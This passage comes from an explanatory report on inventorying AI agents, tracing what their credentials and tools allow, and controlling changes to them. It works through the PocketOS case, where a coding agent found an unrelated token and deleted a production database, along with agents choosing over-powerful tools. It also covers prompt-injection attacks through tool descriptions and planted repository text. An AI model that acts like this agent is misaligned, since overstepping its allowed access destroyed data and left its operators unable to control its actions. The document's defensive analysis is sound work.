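| Network | Ticketing system and paging service only | Read, not tried |
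| Data within reach | Every ticket the company has received, including names and addresses | Tried |
| Text from strangers | Every new ticket | Read |
| Memory | Keeps nothing after a ticket closes | Stated by a developer |
| Autonomy | Works alone, with at most 20 tool calls per ticket | Read |
| Approval gates | None; the instructions ask for approval before a reply, but nothing enforces this | Tried; a reply to a dummy customer went out |
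| Other agents | Cannot start or call any | Read |
| Systems that act on its output | Unknown; billing team to answer by 11 December | None |
| Logs | Harness keeps tool calls for 30 days; Zendesk logs them under the administrator's name | Read |
| **Worst action** | **Delete every ticket the company holds, without approval** | Tried on one dummy ticket |
| Recovery | Nightly backup, but nobody has ever restored from it | Stated |
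| How to stop it | Revoke the Zendesk token; Marsh, Reid and the on-call engineer can do this | Stated, not tried |
| Last check | 3 December 2026; next check after any change, or by 3 March 2027 | |

The notes on alerts and approval in the company's old entry were both wrong. Marsh now has reason to replace the token and fix the alerts this week, and to find out whether the backup works.

The question for the billing team is meant to catch rules like the one that issues store credit on tagged tickets. Marsh's team can't answer it from the support desk, but writing "unknown" with a date at least means somebody has to ask.

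The entry names the credentials but does not contain them. Dutta and Moharir likewise designed their format so that companies don't have to disclose raw credentials or the full text of their prompts. An attacker could still use a complete inventory to choose which agents to target, so few people should be able to read all of it.

### What standards and law require

The agencies' advice on registries is the closest thing to an official description of such an inventory. The agencies also recommend a registry of components from other companies and refer buyers of agents to US guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain, but none of this is binding.

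The US standards agency, NIST, is still preparing most of its work on agents. It started an agent standards programme in early 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). That February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Identity standards matter for inventories because an operator can't keep a reliable list of agents that share a login.

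NIST also has a large catalogue of security controls and is writing selections from it for particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one selection for single agents and another for groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".) By early December 2026, NIST had released only an outline of the selection for predictive AI. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes another document from October, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. That document is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, so a retailer would find little in it about listing its own agents.

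The European Union's AI Act imposes documentation duties, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider of such a system must prepare technical documentation that covers its design, its purpose and how it interacts with other hardware and software. The organisation that uses it must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts.

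A support agent that only handles tickets would probably fall outside the high-risk class. Even for a high-risk system, the provider writes the technical documentation before it knows which access tokens a customer will hand over. An operator who keeps only the provider's documents will have a good description of the product but no record of what its own agent can access.

### Why inventories go stale

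Many security teams will object, with good evidence, that an inventory soon becomes paperwork. At Minot, people ignored both the signed schedule and the tracking software, which listed the pylon correctly. Industry experts told the Cyber Safety Review Board that cataloguing software in enough depth to find something like Log4j can take a prohibitive amount of labour. An out-of-date entry can also be worse than none, because people rely on it.

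On the other hand, the board found that the organisations that responded best to Log4j already understood where they used it. Israel's cyber directorate combined scans of live systems with a comprehensive database of their configurations, and it fixed the vulnerability relatively quickly. Its officials mostly credited having the right people and enough resources, so the database was not the only reason. But they used the database and checked it against real machines, which the managers at Minot did not do with their schedule.

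An operator can get developers to add each agent to the inventory by refusing to issue a credential until the agent has an entry. A developer in a hurry may copy the last agent's entry, so a script should fill in whatever it can read from live systems, such as tools, expiry dates and model versions. People then fill in the accountable person, the worst action the agent could take and the open questions. The operator still needs a procedure for updating the entry whenever the agent changes.

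Refusing credentials may lead staff who find the form tedious to run an agent through their own login, where it is harder to find. It therefore seems sensible to apply the rule first to systems where an agent could do something irreversible, and to keep the form short everywhere else. A company with two hundred agents and one week for the task should first record only the owner, the credentials and the worst action for each, and then complete the entries for the agents whose worst action would be hardest to undo.

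## Working out what credentials and tools allow

A credential may allow far more than its name suggests, so even a complete inventory of an agent's credentials can be misleading. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too.

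In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. The agent hit a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production data.

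Three of the four conditions for an action were already met. The model could write the request, its command line could send it, and Railway was reachable over the internet. The file supplied the fourth, a credential that Railway would accept.

### What PocketOS and Railway believed

Crane did not know that the token could delete anything, and wrote that PocketOS would never have stored it if the company had known. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the token had the broadest access Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

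Crane had complained that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful, and that nobody could limit one by operation or by environment. Railway's *Public API* supports the complaint about operations but not the one about environments. An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one environment within one project. A project token for staging would therefore have kept the agent out of production. But none of the three types is limited to a kind of operation, such as changing domains. If PocketOS had used a project token to manage its production domains, that token could probably still have deleted the production volume.

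When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an action produces a plausible account rather than a record of what led to it. The agent also quoted an instruction against destructive commands, but the instruction, like the approval rule at the retailer's support desk, did not enforce anything.

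Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also seemed surprised. According to Crane, he first responded, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Yet a Railway employee had explained the danger to another customer less than two weeks earlier. That customer, antjanlaban (2026, *Postgress volume lost*), had used the same API call on 13 April to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one. The employee replied that the call deleted data immediately and permanently, as the documentation stated. Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems.

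The earlier case, in which antjanlaban lost a production database through the same call, also weakens one of Railway's explanations. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) contrasts agents with people, who it says hesitate before a bad command, but the case suggests that not everyone does.

Crane's account of the backups needs a correction, because Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports the recovery and reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing it. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. But Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. On the Saturday, before the recovery,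 customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions through the API, and it also delays deleting the backups. These changes make a mistaken deletion much less harmful, but they do not reduce what a token can do. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token.

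Some people on social media blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane's answer, quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, was "Didn't give it access, it found it". That may matter for blame, but it makes no difference to what the agent could do, so an operator has to include every credential an agent can find when working out what it can do.

### How an agent gets more authority than anyone meant to give it

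Some services do not offer a token narrow enough for the job. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API had a read-only option and was told that a token should inherit its user's access. If so, one workaround is to create a user with a limited role and issue the token under that user.

The workaround fails for tokens that do not belong to a person. Railway's *Access groups* describes a feature that restricts which projects each employee can open. A workspace token acts as the workspace itself, so it can still reach every project. An administrator who reviews only the list of people will see restrictions that do not apply to the token. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as administrator access. Outside applications can be given narrower access. Railway's *Scopes and user consent* explains that a user picks the workspaces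 or projects to share, and the application cannot exceed that user's own role.

Agents also inherit authority from the machine they run on or the account they run under. Security engineers call this ambient authority, because a program gets it from its surroundings without anyone having to grant it. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of these servers run on the agent's machine with all the agent's privileges. On a developer's laptop, a tool that looks up maps may be able to read the developer's private keys.

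People who use an agent can also inherit its access. Goel describes a company assistant with credentials for all of the company's source code. An employee who can't open a particular repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. Anyone working out what the assistant can do should also ask who can give it instructions.

Many credentials are easy for an agent to find. Developers often put keys in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the keys out of the source code, but any command the agent runs usually receives them too. Goel gave a test agent a task in such an environment, and it accessed the secrets in all ten runs without safeguards. In another ten runs, a release script sent secrets out every time. Goel designed these situations to expose the problem, so they show how easily it happens but not how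 often it does in practice. Keys can also end up in error logs, which agents commonly read when something fails.

Storing the keys with a hosting provider moves the risk to that provider. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway and decrypted some of the variables its customers had stored there. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at no more than about 100,000, or 1.85% of the total. Thieves used stolen keys to run up roughly $740,000 in AI charges, according to a November 2026 TechRadar report. A key of this kind generally works for anyone who has it, on any machine.

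Tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose an agent can read a file that outsiders edit, process its contents and write the result to disk. Goel points out that an outsider may be able to make the agent write files of their choosing, even though each tool works as described. Bühler and colleagues tested a server that only told the time, but its tool description contained an instruction to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to an attacker's address. The server had no access to a wallet, but the agent also had a payment tool, and the model read both tools' descriptions.

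Calling another agent has a similar effect. An agent that can only read code can still get it changed by asking a second agent that is able to change it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest making an agent and its sub-agents share one set of limits, so that the agent cannot escape its limits by starting a sub-agent.

### Tracing the authority step by step

Since one credential can lead to another, a single list is not enough. The search has to go in rounds:

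1. Find the account the agent runs under, and list the files, environment variables and network addresses that the account can reach.
2. Collect every credential found there, including those meant for other programs.
3. For each credential, find out what the system that issued it will let its holder do.
4. Search whatever it opens for more credentials, automatic processes and other agents. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round turns up nothing new.

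At PocketOS, the first round would have found the domain token in an unrelated file. The second would have shown that the token gave access to the whole Railway account, including production. Railway's API also has operations for managing stored variables and resetting database passwords, so a third round would have had to follow those. Checking only the credentials the company had issued to the agent would have missed all of this.

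The third step usually takes longest. A token's label and its creator's memory are poor evidence of what it allows. The issuing service's documentation is better, and testing the token is better still. PocketOS could have tested the domain token in a few minutes by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it with the token.

In such trials, a refusal can look like a success. Web services normally report the outcome of a request with a number, and 200 means success. Railway's API returns 200 even when it refuses an action for lack of permission, and lists the refusal as an error inside the reply. A test script that checked only the number would report that the token allowed every action it tried. The result also holds only for the day of the test, since a service may later add powers to an existing key.

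Nobody can be sure of having found every path. Breaking any one of the four conditions blocks a path, and this is often quicker than following it to the end. At the retailer, customers and staff sometimes paste passwords into support tickets, and the agent can read every ticket. The agent can't use a password for the accounts system as long as its sandbox blocks traffic to that system. But the team has read this network rule in the settings without testing it, so it should not rely on the rule yet.

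### Counting the surplus on a GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues give an example of a coding assistant that has more access than its task needs. The assistant connects to GitHub with an older kind of token that covers every repository its user can access. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes only two read-only tools.

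Within that repository, the surplus is 40 − 2 = 38 tools, including all 16 that can write. But the token works in the user's other repositories too. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked case there are 50, of which 48 are private. If each use of one tool on one repository counts as a separate power, then

surplus = (tools × repositories) − powers needed = (40 × 50) − 2 = 1,998.

A token that allows 40 actions in each of 50 repositories allows 2,000 in total. Of these, 800 can change something (16 per repository). The task needs only two of the 2,000, or 0.1%. Each new repository the user joins adds another 40, even if nobody changes the token.

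An operator can shrink this number by limiting the tools, the repositories or both:

| What the token allows | Powers | Able to write | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, all 50 repositories | 2,000 | 800 | 1,998 |
| Two read-only tools, all 50 repositories | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| All tools, one repository | 40 | 16 | 38 |
| Two read-only tools, one repository | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are rough, since some tools do not act on a single repository, and the counts give reading an issue the same weight as overwriting a program. It is more useful to choose a limit by the harm it prevents. In an attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private code and publish it. The second row's limits would have stopped the agent from publishing anything through GitHub. Under the third row's limits, with a token that covered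 only the public repository, the agent would have had no private code to read. An agent that could also send email could still leak private code under the second row's limits, so it is safer to apply both sets.

The limit has to be on the token itself. If a developer hides 38 tools from the model but leaves the token unchanged, the setup looks like the last row of the table. But an agent that has a command line and can read the token can still send requests directly to GitHub, as the agent at PocketOS did to Railway.

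GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens can limit which repositories software can access and which operations it can perform there. Software registered as a GitHub App can also obtain tokens that expire after an hour. Zendesk's scopes limit the kind of operation, while Railway's tokens limit where software can act. A company choosing a service for its agents should check that the service can limit both the operations and where they can be performed.

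### How common excess authority is

The GitHub token is one example, but surveys of real systems suggest that large surpluses of permissions are normal. Parkinson and colleagues cite the two most extreme figures, that cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of automated GitHub workflows had more than they needed.

The first figure comes from a 2023 report that Microsoft presented while announcing products for managing access, so the company had a commercial reason to stress the problem. The measure also counts some necessary permissions as unused, such as an administrator's power to restore a backup, which may be needed only once in three years. The percentage depends, too, on how finely each cloud service divides its permissions. Even so, legitimate emergencies are unlikely to account for most of the other 99%.

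The workflow study, published in 2022, was very large, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance. But it counted a workflow with one unneeded permission the same as one with full control. The figure therefore shows that nearly everyone leaves some unneeded permissions in place, though not how much harm those permissions could do. Both studies predate the wide use of agents and measured permissions set up for people and conventional software. They are still relevant because companies often give agents the same accounts and tokens.

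*When Lower Privileges Suffice* examines whether agents use excess power when they have it. In each of its 544 scenarios a weaker tool would have been enough, yet six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. The scenarios were designed to offer that choice, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower, and the study doesn't measure how many companies give their agents such tools. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that spare permissions are harmless because a well-behaved agent won't use them.

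### Deriving permissions from the code

Working out narrow permissions by hand is slow. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to automate much of this work for MCP servers. One part works out what permissions a server needs, and the other blocks everything else.

The first part produces a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access a server requires, such as reading files or connecting to the network. Bühler and colleagues adapted the list of possible entries from Android's permission system for use on desktop computers. A language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, with a reason for every entry. It does this five times, and a stronger model then compares the drafts with the code and merges them into one. In the drafts that Bühler and colleagues examined, merging mainly removed entries for access the server did not need.

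The second part runs the server in a container, a closed-off environment that starts with no access to the user's files, keys or network. If the manifest includes reading files, the user chooses which folder. If it includes network access, the user chooses which addresses. The container blocks access to every other folder and address, whatever the model or the server attempts.

According to the manifests that Bühler and colleagues produced for 296 popular servers, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables and 74% read files. A typical server therefore has good reason to use the same access that makes a stray key dangerous, and blocking any of these kinds of access entirely would stop most servers from working. Useful limits are narrower, such as allowing access to only one folder, one network address and the one environment variable the server needs.

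The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 manifests, of which developers accepted 17 and rejected four. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, but 74% never answered, and four more manifests were still under discussion. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

In a second, more informative check, two members of the team wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, each spending eight hours on 24 of them. The automatic manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.4%. Many of those decisions were easy, such as whether a database tool needs the camera, and only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the automatic version had left out. These errors are safer because somebody will notice when a missing permission stops a tool from working, while an extra permission can stay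 hidden for years.

The expense and delay are small. Generating two sets of manifests for all 296 servers, one with AgentBound's own list and one with Android's for comparison, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and less than a thousandth of a second to each later operation. The larger burden is on users' attention, because they have to approve folders and addresses, and approve them again whenever they change.

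In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped nine attacks that tried to reach files, commands or addresses outside the permitted set. Attacks that stayed within the permitted set succeeded. In one, the time server redirected payments, which worked because the payment tool was allowed to make payments. Another attack inserted hostile commands into a database that the server had to use anyway.

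A container might have prevented PocketOS's loss, depending on what the agent needed to reach. AgentBound wraps MCP servers, while Cursor's agent sent its request from a command line. But a similar container around the command line, with access only to the staging folder, would have kept the token out of reach if the file containing it was elsewhere. If the agent had needed Railway for its normal work, the container would have had to allow Railway's address. Requests to change a domain and to delete a volume both go to that address, so a rule about addresses cannot allow one and block the other. Only a narrower token or a check at Railway could have done so.

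### The case for broad access

Many developers know all this and still issue broad tokens, for good reasons. They can't foresee every task, and a token that suits an agent's work at first may block it later. Parkinson and colleagues note that predictions of what a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad. Narrow access also means more interruptions, and people who face many approval prompts tend to approve whatever gets the work moving. Someone also has to create, renew and keep track of all the narrow tokens, which Goel lists as a drawback.

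These are good arguments for broad access in places where mistakes do little damage. A company can let its agent do almost anything in staging, provided that nothing there gives access to production. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent working in it could read a token that gave access to both. Making actions reversible also lets a company leave more permissions in place, as Railway's 48-hour delay now does for deletion. This doesn't protect secrets, because the owner can't take back a copy of private data or a key.

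The objection about unforeseen tasks is strongest against permissions that never change. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege instead. An agent has a small amount of access all the time and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set, for minutes at a time. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see the price of each option before it chooses. The price per minute is

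price = power borrowed × *s*, where *s* = 1 / (1 − *p*).

In their example, reading one repository counts as 1 unit of power and writing to it as 3. The value *p* measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, which here means untrusted text, private data and a way to send things out or change them. With one of the three present, *p* is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. With two, *s* rises to 3, and the system refuses the third whatever the budget.

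Suppose the agent has to read issues written by strangers in a public repository and then fix a build there. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing read and write access uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds the second part of the combination, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3. An agent that borrowed both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that read for six minutes, then wrote for six and gave both back would use 93, including 12 added for asking twice. The second agent would finish the same job without an interruption and hold write access for less than a third of the time.

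Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack in which planted text told an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories before its budget ran short, but the system refused each attempt to publish. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet shown that real models will economise when they see a price. The refusal works either way, but it would also block a developer who legitimately wanted to move private code into a public project.

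In theory, this is a persuasive reply to the case for broad access, but it works only if every credential the agent can use comes from the system that sets the prices. Parkinson and colleagues exclude credentials that the operator has not declared. PocketOS's domain token was stored in a file, and an agent that found it could have used it to access Railway directly without spending any of its budget.

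## Keeping the record true when systems change

Tracing an agent's credentials shows what it can do that day. A week later, an administrator may have widened a token's permissions, or a supplier may have replaced the model. Configuration management means recording what a system consists of, approving changes to it, and auditing the record against the actual system. Carmakers, drug makers and IT departments all use it. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) explains how US government agencies should apply it to their computers.

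### How configuration management works

The procedure has five parts:

1. Identify the items. An item is a part of the system that the team tracks and controls as one unit. It can be as large as a whole application or as small as one settings file.
2. Approve a baseline, which is a description of the items that people have formally reviewed and agreed on. After that, the baseline can change only through the change procedure.
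3. Control changes. Someone records each request, works out how it would affect security and tests it. An authorised person who did not make the request then approves or refuses it. After the change, someone confirms that it went in correctly before closing the request.
4. Keep account of status. The team updates the baseline after every change and keeps the old versions, so that it can return to one or find out what was running on a given day.
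5. Audit the record against the real system, looking both for differences and for parts that nobody recorded.

People will still make changes without asking. Some have never heard of the procedure, and others believe it doesn't apply to them. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise organisations to limit who is technically able to change a system. In an emergency, staff can act first, but somebody should review the change as soon as possible.

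NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, turns these steps into requirements. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services sold to the US government, lists them in *Configuration Management (CM)*. A company selling these services must analyse the security effects of a change before making it, and update the baseline whenever it installs or upgrades a component. It must also configure the system to provide only the functions its mission needs. Stricter options in the catalogue include requiring two people to authorise sensitive changes and using software to block every change until it has the required approvals.

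### What to control in an AI agent

For an agent, the items are the parts that can make a new action possible or affect which actions the model chooses. The retailer's support agent has six kinds:

| Item | Who can change it | A change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's supplier | The new model can work out steps that the old one could not |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Two developers | Someone deletes the line about asking before a reply |
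| Tools and their descriptions | The connector's supplier | An update adds a function, or rewrites the text that tells the model when to use one |
| Credentials | The Zendesk administrator and Zendesk | A replacement token has no scope, so it can write as well as read |
| Network rules | A network engineer | The sandbox can reach the billing system |
| Memory | A developer, by switching it on; after that, the agent and anyone whose text it stores | A customer's message from March affects a reply in June |

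In four of the six rows, someone outside the retailer can make the change, and that person has probably never seen its change procedure.

The procedure works badly for an agent's memory, because the contents can change with every task and nobody could approve each change. The team can instead put rules in the baseline for what the agent may store, how long it may keep it, and whose text may enter the memory.

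### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after it failed to update one of eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, traces the loss to a decision in 2003.

Knight's SMARS program took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until it had bought or sold enough shares. Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not know for the next seven years that the dormant function was dangerous.

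In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old code's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

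When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, but orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started Power Peg too. The old code had been safe only as long as no order set that flag. Johnson and colleagues recommend keeping old versions to return to, which is good advice, but a team has to restore all the connected items together. An operator that restores last month's model but keeps this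 month's tools may create a combination that nobody has tested.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the loss. Perhaps it could have, but people can skip checks, as several in a row did at Minot. A program that compared the code on all eight servers would have been more dependable, and it would have found that one differed from the rest. Knight also had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

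Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been safer than any of these checks, because the flag on the eighth server would have had no code to activate. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the loss.

### MCAS and the description of a change

Boeing intentionally changed its 737 MAX airliner but described the change as smaller than it was. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

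In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. They worried that presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. They agreed to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, a function the 737 already had. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted the plan.

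Boeing denies hiding anything and says its staff repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, but they complain that Boeing played it down. The notes of the 2013 meeting are good evidence for that.

A 2016 redesign extended MCAS to low speeds, according to a summary of the House report on AirInsight, an aviation news site. According to an inspector general's report covered by AIN (2020), the redesign also significantly increased how far MCAS could lower the nose, and Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents about this increase. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

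Within hours of the approval of MCAS's redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. It said MCAS operated only "WAY outside" normal flight, which described the original version better than the redesigned one. The FAA agreed, and pilots flew the aircraft without knowing that MCAS was there. Boeing's design assumed that a pilot would recognise and correct a wrong MCAS command within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken 10 seconds, with "catastrophic" results, and Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020).

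The record stayed incomplete even after the first crash, which killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight. Boeing's bulletin to pilots eight days later did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November 2018. The FAA's later review (2022) lists safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to repeat its commands, and the extent of its authority over the aircraft's trim.

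An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. An international panel of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its implications hard to see. The process failed because the scrutiny a change received depended on how the company described it.

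A change request should state everything the function will be able to do after the change. A reviewer might approve a "minor update to the ticket connector" without realizing that the agent will be able to delete every ticket. The reviewer should also compare the result with the first approved version as well as the latest one, because several small increases in capability can add up to a large one. The people who work with the system every day need the new description too, since they will have to respond if something goes wrong.

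### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

Knight and Boeing had at least changed the software that failed, but with Google's API keys, a credential became more powerful even though its owner had not changed it.

A website that shows a Google map includes a key, a string of characters that Google uses to identify which customer to bill. For years Google told developers that these keys were not secrets and instructed them to paste them into public web pages. Each key belongs to a project, which groups the Google services that a customer uses. Unless the owner restricts it, a key works with every service enabled in its project. If a colleague enabled Google's Gemini AI service in the same project, the published Maps key could give access to Gemini too, and Google sent no warning.

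Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes a scan by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys. The company's researchers searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also worked with Gemini. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. The researchers tested that key by using it to request a list of Gemini's models, and the request succeeded.

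Anyone who copied such a key could read files that its owner had uploaded to Gemini, or use the service at the owner's expense. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats users' reports of unexpected bills, including one of $10,000 for a small Canadian business and one of $82,000 in 48 hours. The count of keys is more reliable than these reports, though it is probably too low because no archive covers the whole web. It also doesn't show how many of the keys gave access to private files.

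Google first replied that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug in December 2025, after researchers at Truffle Security showed it examples from Google's own websites. The researchers published their findings in February 2026. Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May, and Gemini began rejecting unrestricted ones on 19 June. Google also planned to stop accepting standard keys for Gemini by September and replace them with a new kind that works only with Gemini by default.

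An audit of the Maps key against its baseline would have found no difference, because the key, its settings and the web page it was on had not changed. Only the project's list of enabled services had changed. The key was "unrestricted", so its access grew whenever someone added a service. The retailer's old Zendesk token has the same flaw. A baseline should therefore name the services and operations that a credential may use, and record the list of enabled services as a separate item.

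### When vendors change an agent

The Maps keys gained new capabilities only after someone on the customer's side enabled Gemini. A vendor can also change what an agent does without the customer doing anything.

A vendor can suddenly tighten or loosen the limits on an agent. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway made deletions through its API recoverable. Its customers' agents kept the same tokens, but the same deletion request no longer destroyed data immediately. Google's change on 19 June was also an improvement, but an agent that still called Gemini with an unrestricted key would have lost access that day. If that agent's job was to flag urgent messages, its operator's record would still have listed a safeguard that had stopped working.

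Model updates are harder to judge because the permissions stay the same. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that models differ in how often they choose an unnecessarily powerful tool. It compared different models rather than successive versions of one, so it does not show how much an update changes this behaviour. But the retailer's upgrades arrive automatically, so its agent could suddenly start making different choices. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the retailer can stay on the one it has approved while it examines the next. This only delays the switch, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

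Vendors also switch on new features by default. An assistant that could only draft messages may gain the ability to send them in an update, and its account may already have permission to do so.

Changes to tool descriptions are the easiest to miss. A harness commonly fetches the descriptions from the tool's server when it connects, so the supplier can rewrite them after the customer's review. Bühler and colleagues' test server, which told the time but had a description that redirected payments, shows what a rewrite could do. A server could pass a review in March with an accurate description and acquire a similar instruction in April. A permissions check would find nothing because the permissions would be the same. Comparing each description's hash with that of the approved version would reveal the edit, and the harness could refuse to load the tool until someone had read the new text.

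Customers can also require vendors to tell them about changes. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to cloud services by how much they alter the risk:

| Kind of change | Example | When the vendor must notify agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Refreshing access tokens, updating firewall rules | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if customer data goes to no new service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
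| Transformative | Adding an AI function that uses customer data in a new way | At least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 before, and within 5 after finishing |

Operators of agents should adapt these categories before using them. FedRAMP wrote them for cloud service vendors, for whom refreshing a token is routine maintenance. For an agent, a new token or firewall rule can supply a missing condition that a dangerous capability needs to become active. A new model can also make an agent more capable without sending data anywhere new, and under these rules a government customer might hear about the change two weeks later.

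The vendor also chooses the category, which gives it the same reason Boeing's employees had to understate a change. FedRAMP partly guards against this by requiring vendors to record how they classified each change and to show those records on request.

### When to approve an agent again

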